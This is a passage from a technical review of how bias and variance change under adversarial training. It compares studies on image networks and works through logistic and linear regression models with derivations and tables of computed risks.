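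### Does variance or bias dominate?

The two studies disagree most about clean images. Yu and colleagues found that bias makes up most of the standard risk, while Liu reports that variance does. They agree that bias is the larger term under attack. Liu's claim about clean images comes from plots comparing learning-rate schedules and image augmentation, not from the comparison of losses across radii.

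Some of the differences between the experiments don't help explain why variance exceeds bias in Liu's results, unless they lower bias even more than variance. Liu's network had fewer layers. In ordinary training, Yang and colleagues found that shallower networks have higher bias and lower variance, although the differences in variance were only around 0.01. If this carries over to adversarial training, a shallower network should make variance less important. Liu also used stronger augmentation, including random erasing, which blanks out part of each training picture. By Liu's own measurements, it lowers variance on both clean and attacked images. The learning-rate schedule, which rises from zero to a maximum and returns to zero, is supposed to lower variance too.

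Training set size does not explain the difference between the two sweeps either, because both split CIFAR-10 into halves. Size could have mattered, since Yang and colleagues found that both bias and variance increase when ordinary networks learn from fewer images.

A more promising candidate is the formula. Yu and colleagues decompose the *squared* distance between prediction and label. The formula in Liu's paper has no squares:

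$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f_T\|=\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar f\|+\mathbb{E}\,\|f_T-\bar f\|$$

This identity does not hold as written. By the triangle inequality, the left side is never larger than the right and is usually smaller, so the two terms do not add up to the risk. The missing squares may be only a notation error, since Liu cites Yu and colleagues as the source of the decomposition. But if the plots also use unsquared distances, that can change which of the two terms is larger.

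Suppose the average prediction is at a distance of 1 from the label on one picture in ten and exactly right on the rest, while individual networks are at a distance of 0.2 from the average on every picture. With squared distances, the bias is 0.10 and the variance is 0.04. Without squaring, the "bias" is still 0.10 but the "variance" is 0.20. Squaring gives most weight to a few large errors, such as shared mistakes on difficult pictures, and greatly reduces the contribution of small disagreements spread over the whole test set.

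Liu gives no values for these curves, so readers cannot recompute them. The paper also describes the variance of its finished recipe as extremely low, which is hard to reconcile with variance dominating the risk unless bias was even lower. On balance, the finding of Yu and colleagues is better supported, because they use a decomposition whose terms do add up and got the same result on several datasets and in both norms. Liu's claim is perhaps only a reason to repeat the measurement with stated values.

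Liu also credits Yu and colleagues with the view that adversarial training raises variance and so causes overfitting. That view fits only the rising part of their variance curve. Their main conclusion is that most of the lost accuracy on clean images comes from bias.

More recent work does give variance a larger role, but in a different failure called robust overfitting, where robust test accuracy declines while the fit to the attacked training set keeps improving. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) studies this in "student" networks, which learn from the class probabilities of an already robust "teacher" instead of from plain labels. It decomposes the cross-entropy risk on attacked images and compares the students of different teachers. Students of overconfident teachers had higher adversarial variance and overfitted more.

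The paper describes high adversarial variance as the cause of the overfitting, but its evidence is a clear correlation, and an overconfident teacher could well cause both the variance and the overfitting. Like Liu's comparison of losses, the result indicates that variance depends on the targets a network trains on as well as on the radius. Adversarial variance may also be a small part of the robust risk at every radius and still account for much of the difference between two training methods, or between an earlier and a later stage of the same training run.

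### Is a larger radius like a narrower network?

Yu and colleagues compare increasing the training radius to narrowing the network. They base this analogy on experiments by Yang and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers. Yang and colleagues used ordinary training and varied the width of a 34-layer residual network from an eighth of the standard width to four times it. As the network narrows, the bias and variance curves have the same shapes as they do when the radius increases.

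The width result is fairly well established. Yang and colleagues saw bias fall steadily and variance peak once as width increased, in other architectures and on four datasets, including CIFAR-100 and a collection of clothing pictures. They also point to the same variance peak in the plots of *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, whose discussion focused on the decline in variance.

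The analogy applies the usual explanation of double descent to attacked images. As the ball around each training image grows, a network of fixed size has less freedom in how it fits the data. Near the threshold it can only just fit the data, so the details of the fit depend heavily on the particular training images and variance is high. Beyond the threshold it can no longer fit individual images, and its predictions reflect coarser patterns that any sample of the data would contain. Variance therefore falls, but these patterns leave more images misclassified and bias keeps rising.

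This explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture. Yu and colleagues do not derive a rule for converting a radius into an equivalent width, or prove that variance must peak where the network stops fitting its attacked data. Matching curves are also weaker evidence than they seem. Narrowing an ordinary network lowers its accuracy without making it robust, while a larger training radius lowers accuracy but adds robustness. The two changes must therefore produce different functions, even where bias and variance are similar.

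The analogy depends on the peak in the width experiments lying at the interpolation threshold, which is not fully settled. Yu and colleagues describe the peak as lying there, but Yang and colleagues describe the measured peak only as a rise followed by a fall. In their linear model, which assumes abundant data, the peak and the threshold do not coincide, though earlier theory they cite for limited data does put the peak at the threshold. The peak's location may therefore depend on the amount of data, so it can't be assumed to follow a general law.

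Yang and colleagues also do not claim to know why variance peaks in ordinary networks, and they call this the main unexplained mystery of their results. They guess that regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, lowers variance once the network has grown beyond the dimension of the data. In line with this, a stronger weight penalty lowered variance in their experiments. If the analogy holds, the guess applies to small training radii, where the network has capacity to spare, and would explain why variance is low there. The fall at large radii would need a separate explanation, that the network has too little capacity to fit its training images. An experiment that changed the weight penalty at each radius could test whether variance responds differently on the two sides of the peak.

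The analogy also implies that a wider network should keep fitting its attacked training images up to a larger radius, and that its variance should peak at a larger radius too. Liu's ResNet-18 could in principle be compared with the much wider network of Yu and colleagues, but the two studies differ in augmentation and learning-rate schedule as well as in architecture, and Liu does not report the threshold radius at which the network stops fitting its attacked training images. A clean test would vary width and radius together and hold everything else fixed. If the threshold moved with width but the variance peak did not, the analogy would be wrong about the link between the two, and only a resemblance between curves would remain.

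## Which simplified models reproduce the variance peak

Researchers can test an explanation of the accuracy loss by building it into a small model, with artificial data and a simple classifier, and computing the model's bias and variance at each training radius. Yu and colleagues did this for several explanations and compared the curves with those of image networks, where bias rises steadily with the radius and variance peaks near the robust interpolation threshold. A model whose variance only rises cannot fully explain those networks. Matching both curves does not prove an explanation correct, because models that work differently may match them too.

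### Fresh noise and fixed noise

The smallest change to adversarial training is to replace the adversarial perturbations with random noise. Randomized smoothing, a method for building classifiers with guaranteed robustness, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the training images and draws new noise for every batch. At test time, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy receives that label with probability p > 1/2, no perturbation with Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the returned label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this bound is 0.58.

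Random noise disturbs a classifier far less than an attack does. If a linear score gives n pixel values weights of equal size m, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε shifts the score by εmn. Noise with standard deviation σ typically shifts it by only σm√n, because most of the random changes cancel. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, σ would have to be about 55 times ε to have the same effect. For an attack at 8/255, that is a σ of about 1.7, though pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

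Yu and colleagues still found that variance rose and then fell as they increased σ when they added fresh noise during training. The peak therefore does not require an attacker who picks the worst direction. It disappeared when they added noise to each image only once, before training.

A likely reason is that fixed noise leaves the network with one point per image to fit, whereas fresh noise gives it a cloud. Over 200 epochs, a network sees 200 noisy copies of every image, and at high noise levels the clouds around images of different classes become hard to separate. Linear regression shows the difference exactly. With fresh noise ξ, the expected squared loss on one example is

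$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big(y-w\cdot(x+\xi)\big)^2=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

The second term penalizes large weights, which prevents a perfect fit at any σ above zero unless all the labels are zero. Fixed noise adds no such penalty. A model with more weights than examples can then almost always fit all n examples exactly, however large σ is, so increasing fixed noise does not take it past its interpolation threshold.

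*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) describes adversarial training as adaptive rather than static data augmentation. Fresh noise lies between the two, since it changes throughout training but ignores the network's current weaknesses. Fresh noise produces the peak and fixed noise doesn't, so having to fit a whole neighbourhood seems to matter more than how the procedure picks points from it.

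This comparison is better evidence than a resemblance between two curves, because the images and the type of noise stay the same and only when the noise is drawn changes. However, part of the difference in variance could come from lost information, since fixed noise permanently destroys some of the information in the images, while fresh noise averages out over many epochs and the network can recover the original picture.

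### Boxes around points in the plane

The idea that the decision boundary has to bend around the training points comes from a two-dimensional drawing. Yu and colleagues turned it into an experiment with two classes, a margin of 1/4 between the true boundary and the data, and 20 training points.

As ε grows, the corners of the squares nearest to the straight boundary cross it. If the closest points are 1/4 away from a boundary sloping at 45 degrees, their squares first touch it at a radius of about 0.18. Beyond that radius, the boundary has to bend around each corner that would cross it, first into one class's side and then into the other's, until it looks like an irregular staircase.

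The notches fall in different places for each sample of 20 points, so classifiers trained on different samples disagree about test points close to the line. Larger squares make the notches wider and deeper, which enlarges the region of disagreement and increases variance.

The variance doesn't come down again in two dimensions. Twenty points leave a lot of empty space, and when a square crosses the line, there is often no square of the other class directly opposite. A flexible classifier can still draw its boundary through the gaps, so it keeps following individual points instead of having to ignore them.

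In their summary table, Yu and colleagues list two failures for this case: variance does not rise and then fall, and it does not peak near the interpolation threshold. Their main text gives a different second failure, but the one in the table clearly holds, because a curve that only rises can't peak at the threshold. As drawn, the picture explains the rise in variance but not the later fall.

The peak doesn't appear in the plane, but it does in 10 or more dimensions with ten training points for each dimension. Whether the explanation passes the test therefore depends on the example's dimension, which has nothing to do with the idea behind the explanation. Since images have thousands of dimensions, the failure in the plane doesn't rule the explanation out for them.

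It is less clear why dimension matters. One possibility is that the boxes reach much further in higher dimensions. The corner of an ℓ∞ ball lies ε√d from its centre, which is 1.4ε in two dimensions, 3.2ε in ten and 10ε in a hundred. A boundary whose direction depends equally on all coordinates therefore meets the boxes at a smaller radius. The data also become sparser. 20 points can easily occupy all four quadrants of a plane, but 100 points cannot occupy all 1,024 corresponding regions of a ten-dimensional space. At some radius, a classifier may then be unable to go around every box and have to use a simpler boundary, which would differ less between samples. This is a conjecture, and the two-dimensional drawing does not help check it.

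### Logistic regression with an attacker

Logistic regression lets us calculate much more. In Yu and colleagues' version, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ, where μ has length 1, with standard deviation σ = 0.7 in every coordinate. There are 100 dimensions and 100 training examples. Because the clouds overlap, even a classifier built from the true μ would be right only 92% of the time.

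Let θ be the weights, and let the attacker move an input by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm. The logistic loss falls as yx·θ rises, so the attacker wants yδ·θ to be as low as possible. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it cannot go below −ε‖θ‖, and δ = −εyθ/‖θ‖ reaches that value. The inner maximum therefore has a closed form:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\log\big(1+e^{-y(x+\delta)\cdot\theta}\big)=\log\big(1+e^{-y\,x\cdot\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|}\big)$$

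This is the earlier ℓ∞ formula with the Euclidean length of the weights in place of the sum of their absolute values. It requires no approximate attack, so a weak attack cannot distort the result.

Variance also rose and then fell in this model. The only difference from the image pattern was that bias fell slightly before it began to rise. The closed form helps explain both ends of the curves.

### Small radii: the result depends on when training stops

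Write $z_i=y_ix_i$, so that a classifier is right about example i when $z_i\cdot\theta$ is positive. The maximum margin is the largest distance from the boundary that a single direction can guarantee for every example:

$$\gamma=\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \min_i\ z_i\cdot u$$

If ε is smaller than γ, the loss has no minimum. With weights θ = su, where u is the best direction and s is a positive length, the exponent in the loss is at most −s(γ − ε) for every example. The loss therefore approaches zero as s grows, but it is positive at any finite length. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves this for the exponential loss and notes that the analysis extends to the logistic loss. It also shows that a unique finite minimiser exists when ε is larger than γ.

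*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) gives a formula for γ for Gaussian classes when the numbers of examples and dimensions are both large. When the two numbers are equal and σ = 0.7, γ is about 0.71. Below roughly that radius, the model's bias and variance are computed from weights that were still growing when training stopped.

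*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that at ε = 0, gradient descent on separable data makes the direction of the weights converge to the maximum-margin direction. An ℓ2 attack lowers the margin of every unit direction by the same amount, ε, so the maximum-margin direction stays the same. Li and colleagues accordingly find the same limiting direction at every radius below γ. Given unlimited training, the classifiers at ε = 0 and ε = 0.6 would make the same predictions, all with complete confidence.

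If training continued forever, bias and variance would therefore be constant from zero to about 0.71. The initial rise in variance and the initial fall in bias must be due to finite training.

A rough calculation suggests how. Keep only the growth of the weights in the maximum-margin direction, use the exponential loss, and treat every example as lying exactly at the margin. With g = γ − ε, the length s then obeys

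$$\frac{ds}{dt}=g\,e^{-gs},\qquad s(t)=\frac{\ln(1+g^2t)}{g}$$

where t is the step size times the number of steps. For γ = 0.71, the lengths are:

| Training radius ε | Length at t = 1,000 | Length at t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| 0.50 | 18.1 | 40.0 |
| 0.65 | 25.4 | 98.1 |
| 0.70 | 9.5 | 240 |

For the same amount of training, a larger attack radius ε produces weights with a larger norm, until ε comes very close to the margin. Attacked examples keep a larger loss, so training on them keeps increasing the norm. Li and colleagues saw this in an experiment on four points in the plane, where the weights grew much faster with ε at 95% of the maximum margin than in ordinary training.

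Longer weights make the probabilities more extreme. With a length of 8.8 in the maximum-margin direction, about a quarter of test inputs would receive a probability between 5% and 95% for their correct class, compared with only about 9% at a length of 25.4. More extreme probabilities lower the bias on inputs that all copies classify correctly and raise the variance on inputs where the copies disagree. This explanation fits the slight initial fall in bias and the rise in variance, but only an experiment that varied the stopping time could confirm it.

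Training for longer is not a practical way to remove the dependence, because in ordinary training the gap between the current direction and its limit shrinks only like 1/log T after T steps. Li and colleagues obtain a rate of about 1/√T with ℓ2 attacks, but they have to bring ε closer to the maximum margin as T increases. Ordinary and adversarial training stopped after the same number of steps may therefore be at quite different distances from the same limit.

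Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that for ℓ∞ attacks and any constant step size, the gap in direction shrinks at least as fast as ln ln t / ln t, where t is now the number of steps. An example with two training points shows that no faster rate holds in general. Going from a thousand steps to a million lowers ln ln t / ln t only from 0.28 to 0.19. They also show that, for any radius and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the training loss is still above its minimum by an amount that depends only on the radius.

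The same sensitivity exists outside logistic regression. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) notes that adversarial training depends more than ordinary training does on training time, early stopping and the learning-rate schedule. When Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 9 apart, the loss on clean training images fell faster with attacks than without, especially in narrow networks. A sweep over radii may therefore partly measure how far each network got in a fixed number of epochs.

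### Large radii: all the weights become zero

At the other end of the range, the answer doesn't depend on stopping at all. Let $\bar z$ be the average of the $z_i$. The function log(1 + eˢ) is convex, so its average over the examples is at least its value at the average exponent:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-z_i\cdot\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|}\big)\ \ge\ \log\big(1+e^{-\bar z\cdot\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|}\big)\ \ge\ \log\big(1+e^{(\varepsilon-\|\bar z\|)\|\theta\|}\big)$$

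The second step uses $\bar z\cdot\theta\le\|\bar z\|\,\|\theta\|$. If ε is at least $\|\bar z\|$, the right side is never below log 2, and θ = 0 attains that value, so the best classifier has all its weights equal to zero. If ε is smaller than $\|\bar z\|$, a short step from zero in the direction of $\bar z$ lowers the loss, so the best weights are no longer zero. The change happens exactly at ε = $\|\bar z\|$.

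With θ = 0, the model gives both classes a probability of one half for every input, whatever its training set. Its variance is therefore zero, so the whole risk is bias, which equals log 2 (about 0.69) for cross-entropy and 0.5 for squared loss.

For the Gaussian classes, $\bar z$ is μ plus an average of 100 noise vectors. Its squared length is on average

$$\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2\frac{d}{n}=1+0.49=1.49$$

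so its length is about 1.22. The exact value varies between training sets by around 0.06 in either direction, which means that some copies reach zero slightly before others.

The model's useful range of radii is therefore short, because the stopping time matters up to about 0.71 and every classifier is the same constant from about 1.22. Variance is positive at ε = 0 and must be zero at 1.22, so it has to fall in between. The algebra guarantees this half of the match with image networks, and the fall would also occur for many kinds of data that have nothing else in common with images.

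In logistic regression, variance falls because the weights shrink, which pulls the probabilities towards one half. Variance can therefore disappear even if the classifiers still choose different classes. The measurements on image networks do not establish whether variance falls for the same reason there.

### Similar curves, opposite changes in accuracy

Bias and variance can conceal a difference in standard accuracy between the logistic model and image networks. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that, with ℓ2 attacks, the logistic model's standard accuracy does not change as long as the attacked training data remain separable. Beyond that point, adversarial training improves it. In contrast, the accuracy of image networks on clean images falls as the attack radius grows.

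Their formulas give estimates for the data used here. The cosine of the angle between the maximum-margin direction and μ is about 0.64, which gives an accuracy of 82%. As ε approaches 1.22, the weights shrink towards zero and their direction approaches that of $\bar z$. This direction is closer to μ, with a cosine of 0.82 and an accuracy of 88%. Averaging uses all 100 examples, while the maximum-margin direction depends only on those nearest the boundary, so noise in those examples affects it more.

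With unlimited training at a small radius, 18% of the predictions would be wrong, all with full confidence, for a squared loss of 0.36. At a radius just below 1.22, only 12% would be wrong, but the squared loss would be nearly 0.50 because every predicted probability would be close to one half. Risk therefore rises even as the number of errors falls, so logistic regression can reproduce the variance peak and most of the rise in bias without reproducing the accuracy loss that these curves were supposed to help explain.

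An ℓ∞ attack lowers a direction's margin by ε times the sum of its absolute weights, so directions that spread their weight over many coordinates lose more. Increasing ε therefore changes which direction is best. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that ℓ∞ attacks reduce standard accuracy while the attacked data are still separable. Over the full range of ε, accuracy can fall, rise and fall again, depending on the number of examples per dimension. An ℓ∞ version of logistic regression would model image networks more closely, at least for small ε.

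A peak near the interpolation threshold is also too common to identify a cause. Even linear regression has a peak in standard risk, and *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* finds that this peak moves towards more parameters per example as ε increases. The direction of the shift is consistent with the idea that a larger radius makes the data harder to fit. It does not support the idea that boundaries bend around boxes, because linear regression has no classes or decision boundary.

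Comparing how the peak moves with training set size would be a stricter test than comparing its shape, because two mechanisms that produce the same curve for one training set may well produce different curves when its size changes. In the logistic model, doubling the training set from 100 to 200 examples lowers the maximum margin from about 0.71 to 0.42, so the threshold comes at a much smaller radius. If the variance peak follows the threshold, it should shift by a similar amount. The same test on images would require training networks on different numbers of examples and recording the peak, the threshold and the standard accuracy for each.

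### A simulation with a planted robust feature

Yu and colleagues also simulated data with one strong feature that small perturbations cannot reverse and many weak features that such perturbations can reverse. The set-up follows a theorem in which an attacker forces a classifier to discard features that are useful on clean inputs. In principle, this should model the accuracy loss more directly than boxes or plain Gaussian classes, because the data include useful features that adversarial training would discard.

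The chosen numbers make it a weak test of that idea. The planted feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while all the weak features together do so only about 84% of the time. If the planted feature is a simple ±1 signal and the weak ones are independent Gaussian variables, the best classifier using all the features is right about 96% of the time. An attacker who made all the weak features useless would therefore reduce clean accuracy by one percentage point, compared with a drop of about eight points in the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues.

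With a limited training set, dropping the weak features may not reduce accuracy at all. A classifier has to estimate a separate weight for every weak feature, and errors in those estimates add variance. Dropping the features removes these errors, which could at least offset the lost information. If so, the curves from this simulation are likely to reflect mainly how hard the weights are to estimate, as in plain logistic regression, rather than a conflict between useful features and robust ones.

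Strengthening the weak features would fix this. If each were about 2.3 times as strong relative to its noise, together they would be right 99% of the time, and a classifier that had to rely on the planted feature alone would lose at least four points of accuracy. Running the same sweep over ε at both strengths would show whether the conflict itself changes the bias and variance curves.

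## Linear regression, where the trade-off can be calculated

For logistic regression, exact answers exist only at the two ends of the range of radii. In linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, the worst attack has a closed form at every radius, and the standard and robust risks depend on the fitted weights through only two quantities. With unlimited data the variance is zero, so any remaining loss of accuracy is bias.

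### The model and its two risks

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* assumes that each input x has p independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Its label is y = x·θ₀ + w, where θ₀ is the vector of true weights and w is Gaussian noise. The fitted model predicts x·θ, and the attacker may move x by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. The paper divides both risks by p to keep them finite as p grows. V² denotes ‖θ₀‖²/p, and σ² denotes the noise variance divided by p. When V = σ = 1, signal and noise contribute equally to the variance of the labels.

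The radii in this model are small compared with the inputs. With p = 1,000, a typical input has a Euclidean length of about 32, so a perturbation of size 0.5 moves it by about 1.6% of its length. If V = σ = 1 and the model has the true weights, that perturbation can still shift the prediction by half the standard deviation of the noise.

Let e = y − x·θ be the error on the original input. A perturbation δ changes it to e − δ·θ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, δ·θ lies between −ε‖θ‖ and ε‖θ‖, and the attacker picks whichever end pushes the error further from zero. The training loss is therefore

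$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-x_i\cdot\theta|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2$$

Expanding the square gives e² + 2ε‖θ‖|e| + ε²‖θ‖² for each example. The last term is the penalty used in ridge regression, a standard method for keeping weights small. Ridge regression has no equivalent of the middle term, which penalizes long weight vectors more when the errors are large. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove the same formula for any ℓp attack, with a different norm of θ in place of the Euclidean length. For ℓ∞ attacks, this norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

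On a fresh input, e is Gaussian, so its mean absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. With r for the evaluation radius and m = ‖θ‖/√p for the scaled length of the weights, the two risks are

$$\mathrm{SR}=s^2=\sigma^2+\tfrac1p\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,\qquad \mathrm{AR}=s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;r\,s\,m+r^2m^2$$

Standard risk depends only on how far the weights are from the true ones, while robust risk also depends on the length of the weight vector. Ribeiro and Schön show that robust risk lies between one and two times s² + r²m², where s² is the standard risk, r is the maximum size of the perturbation and m is the length of the weight vector. A model with very long weights is therefore not robust, however accurate it is on clean inputs.

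### Unlimited data: the weights shrink

With unlimited data, adversarial training minimises the robust risk itself, at r = ε. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one closest to θ₀ points in the same direction, and it has the lowest robust risk. The solution is therefore θ = cθ₀ for some c between 0 and 1. According to the paper, c = 1/(1 + γ), where γ solves

$$\gamma=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon A}{1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon/A},\qquad A=\frac{s}{m}$$

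With unlimited training data, c is always the same, so the variance is zero and the standard risk is all bias. It equals σ² + (1 − c)²V², where σ² is the label noise and (1 − c)²V² is the error added by shrinking the weights.

These formulas give the following values for V = σ = 1, the setting in which the paper plots its trade-off curve. The paper does not list these values.

| Training radius ε | c | Standard risk | Robust risk at evaluation radius 0.5 |
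|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.048 |
| 0.25 | 0.780 | 1.048 | 1.838 |
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 1.233 | 1.758 |
| 0.886 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first increase in ε improves robustness while raising the standard risk only slightly. Going from ε = 0 to 0.25 lowers the robust risk by 0.210 and raises the standard risk by 0.048. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the robust risk by only 0.080 and raises the standard risk by 0.185. The first step adds less standard risk because that risk is at its minimum when c = 1, so a small change in c from there barely affects it, while the robust risk falls in proportion to the change.

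Both risks get worse as ε increases beyond 0.5. From ε = √π/2 (about 0.886) onward, all the weights are zero, so the model predicts zero for every input. Its robust risk is 2, which is still slightly better than the true weights' 2.048.

The training radii from 0 to 0.5 trace out the Pareto frontier for an evaluation radius of 0.5, which is the set of models where neither of the two risks can be lowered without raising the other. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* proves that, as the number of examples per parameter grows, adversarial training can reach any point on this frontier by choosing ε suitably. The frontier has more than one point because the most accurate weights (c = 1) differ from the most robust ones (c = 0.517). More data can't remove this conflict because it exists at the population level.

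Shrinkage explains why the resulting error is bias. With c = 0.517, the model predicts only about half the true effect of any change in the inputs. A copy trained on another sample makes the same underestimate, so averaging several copies does not reduce this error.

The amount of shrinkage depends on the label noise. For small radii, the formula for γ gives approximately

$$1-c\approx\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{V},\qquad (1-c)^2V^2\approx\tfrac2\pi\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

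so the extra standard risk is proportional to the noise variance and to the square of the radius. If there is no noise at all, the weights don't shrink until ε reaches √(2/π), or about 0.80. Shrinking them by a small fraction u reduces the attacker's effect by εuV but introduces an error whose average size is 0.80uV, which costs more than it saves as long as ε is below 0.80. In a noiseless problem with an evaluation radius under 0.80, the true weights are therefore both the most accurate and the most robust, and the frontier is a single point. The conflict at small radii comes from the attack and the noise together.

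An ℓ∞ attack changes the form of the bias. With the sum of absolute weights in the loss, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta_j=\mathrm{sign}(\theta_{0,j})\,\max\big(|\theta_{0,j}|-T,\,0\big)$$

where the threshold T depends on ε and is the same for every coordinate. If T is 0.2, a true weight of 1 becomes 0.8 and a true weight of 0.1 becomes 0. Training now discards small effects completely, even when many of them together would predict the label well. This resembles the lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and Ribeiro and Schön draw the same comparison for adversarial training in general.

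### Separating bias from variance with limited data

The central theorem of *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* covers the case where the number of examples n and the number of parameters p both grow while n/p stays fixed. The fitted weights θ̂ still vary between training sets, but their squared error ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/p converges to a fixed value a², and their scaled length ‖θ̂‖/√p converges to a fixed value m. Both limits come from an optimisation problem with five unknown numbers, however large n and p are. Simulations with p = 1,000 agree closely with the limits.

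The standard risk is σ² + a², and symmetry can be used to find how much of it is variance. Gaussian inputs and the ℓ2 ball are rotationally symmetric, so rotating the inputs around the axis through θ₀ changes neither the distribution of the training data nor the attack. Every such rotation must therefore leave the average of θ̂ over training sets unchanged. Only multiples of θ₀ have this property, so the average is cθ₀ for some number c.

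To find c, expand ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖² into ‖θ̂‖² − 2θ̂·θ₀ + ‖θ₀‖², divide by p and take the limit. This gives

$$c=\frac{V^2+m^2-a^2}{2V^2},\qquad \text{bias}=\sigma^2+(1-c)^2V^2,\qquad \text{variance}=m^2-c^2V^2$$

The theorem describes the result for a typical training set, while bias and variance are averages over all training sets. The typical result and the averages agree when ε is positive, because θ̂ can't have a higher training loss than zero weights, and this limits the length of θ̂.

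Ordinary least squares provides a check. With two examples per parameter and V = σ = 1, its limits are a² = 1 and m² = 2, so c = 1 and the variance is 1. The only bias is the label noise, as expected.

Ribeiro and Schön use the alternative split, which keeps the training inputs fixed. In ordinary regression with half as many examples as parameters, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the method picks the shortest. Their split then gives a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1, in addition to the label noise. Averaging over the inputs as well, as split-and-retrain does for images, gives 0.25 and 1.25. The difference of 0.25 moves from bias to variance because it depends on which inputs were sampled.

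### Scarce and plentiful data

The paper plots only the total standard risk. The table below gives approximate values for its bias and variance, found by numerically solving an equivalent set of equations for the same limit, again with V = σ = 1. In each cell, the first number is the bias, excluding label noise, and the second is the variance. The standard risk is their sum plus 1 for the noise.

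| Examples per parameter | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 + 1.25 | 0.26 + 1.14 | 0.42 + 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 + 1.00 | 0.17 + 0.26 | 0.67 + 0.03 |
| 10 | 0 + 0.11 | 0.21 + 0.04 | 1 + 0 |
| Unlimited | 0 + 0 | 0.23 + 0 | 1 + 0 |

When data is scarce, adversarial training improves predictions on clean inputs. At two examples per parameter, a radius of 0.5 lowers the standard risk from 2.00 to 1.42, because the variance drops by far more than the bias rises. At ten examples per parameter, there is little variance to remove, and the same radius raises the risk from 1.11 to 1.25. The paper's own curves show the same pattern, with the harmful effect starting at a radius of about 0.15 for ten examples per parameter.

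A small enough radius lowers the standard risk for any finite number of examples per parameter above one. The paper derives the initial slope of the risk, which for V = σ = 1 and κ = n/p works out as

$$-2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\frac{\kappa}{(\kappa-1)^2}$$

The slope is −3.2 at two examples per parameter, −0.20 at ten and −0.016 at a hundred. The bias does not affect the slope, because c − 1 is proportional to ε and the bias depends on (c − 1)², but the variance initially falls in proportion to ε. The benefit soon becomes negligible as the number of examples per parameter grows. At a hundred, the best radius is roughly 0.01 and lowers the risk by about 0.0001.

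At the other end of the range, all the weights reach zero when ε is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac\pi2}\,\sqrt{\frac{V^2}{\sigma^2+V^2}+\frac pn}$$

which follows from asking when a short step away from θ = 0 stops lowering the loss. For V = σ = 1, this radius is 1.98 with half an example per parameter, 1.25 with two and 0.97 with ten. Scarcer data keep the weights away from zero for longer, because chance correlations between inputs and labels give the model something to fit.

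In every row with limited data, bias rises with the radius and variance falls. Bias also rose steadily in the image networks of Yu and colleagues, but variance rose before it fell, so linear regression accounts for only part of their result. In the logistic model, the initial rise in variance came from weights that were still growing when training stopped. Linear regression has a finite best solution at every positive radius, so it lacks this effect, and the table shows no initial rise. This is at least consistent with unfinished training contributing to the rise elsewhere.

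The row with half an example per parameter also shows that a model can gradually lose the ability to interpolate without a peak in variance. At ε = 0 the model fits every training label exactly. In the numerical solution, it still fits about 87% of the original examples exactly at a radius of 0.5, but only about 42% at a radius of 1, and the variance falls throughout. The comparison with images is imperfect because in regression the attack leaves a positive loss on every training example unless the weights are zero, so there is no robust interpolation threshold in the sense of Yu and colleagues.

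Limited data also affect which training radius is best for robustness. With unlimited data, the best training radius equals the evaluation radius by construction. With two examples per parameter and an evaluation radius of 0.5, training at 0.5 gives a robust risk of about 2.31, which is worse than the 2 of a model that always predicts zero. Training at a radius of 1 lowers the robust risk to about 1.97. The larger radius compensates for overfitting but raises the standard risk from 1.42 to 1.70.

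### A peak that moves with the radius

The benefit is greatest when the numbers of examples and parameters are almost equal. At this interpolation threshold, the data barely constrain the weights along some directions in input space, and the standard risk of ordinary least squares grows without limit. Even a small positive radius penalises the huge weights that cause this and sharply reduces the risk.

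As the radius ε increases, this double-descent peak moves towards more parameters per example, but it also gets lower. As a result, the risk of a model of fixed size doesn't rise and fall as the peak moves past it. This is a problem for the argument that raising the radius is double descent in reverse, because a peak in risk as the number of parameters per example varies doesn't guarantee a peak as the radius varies.

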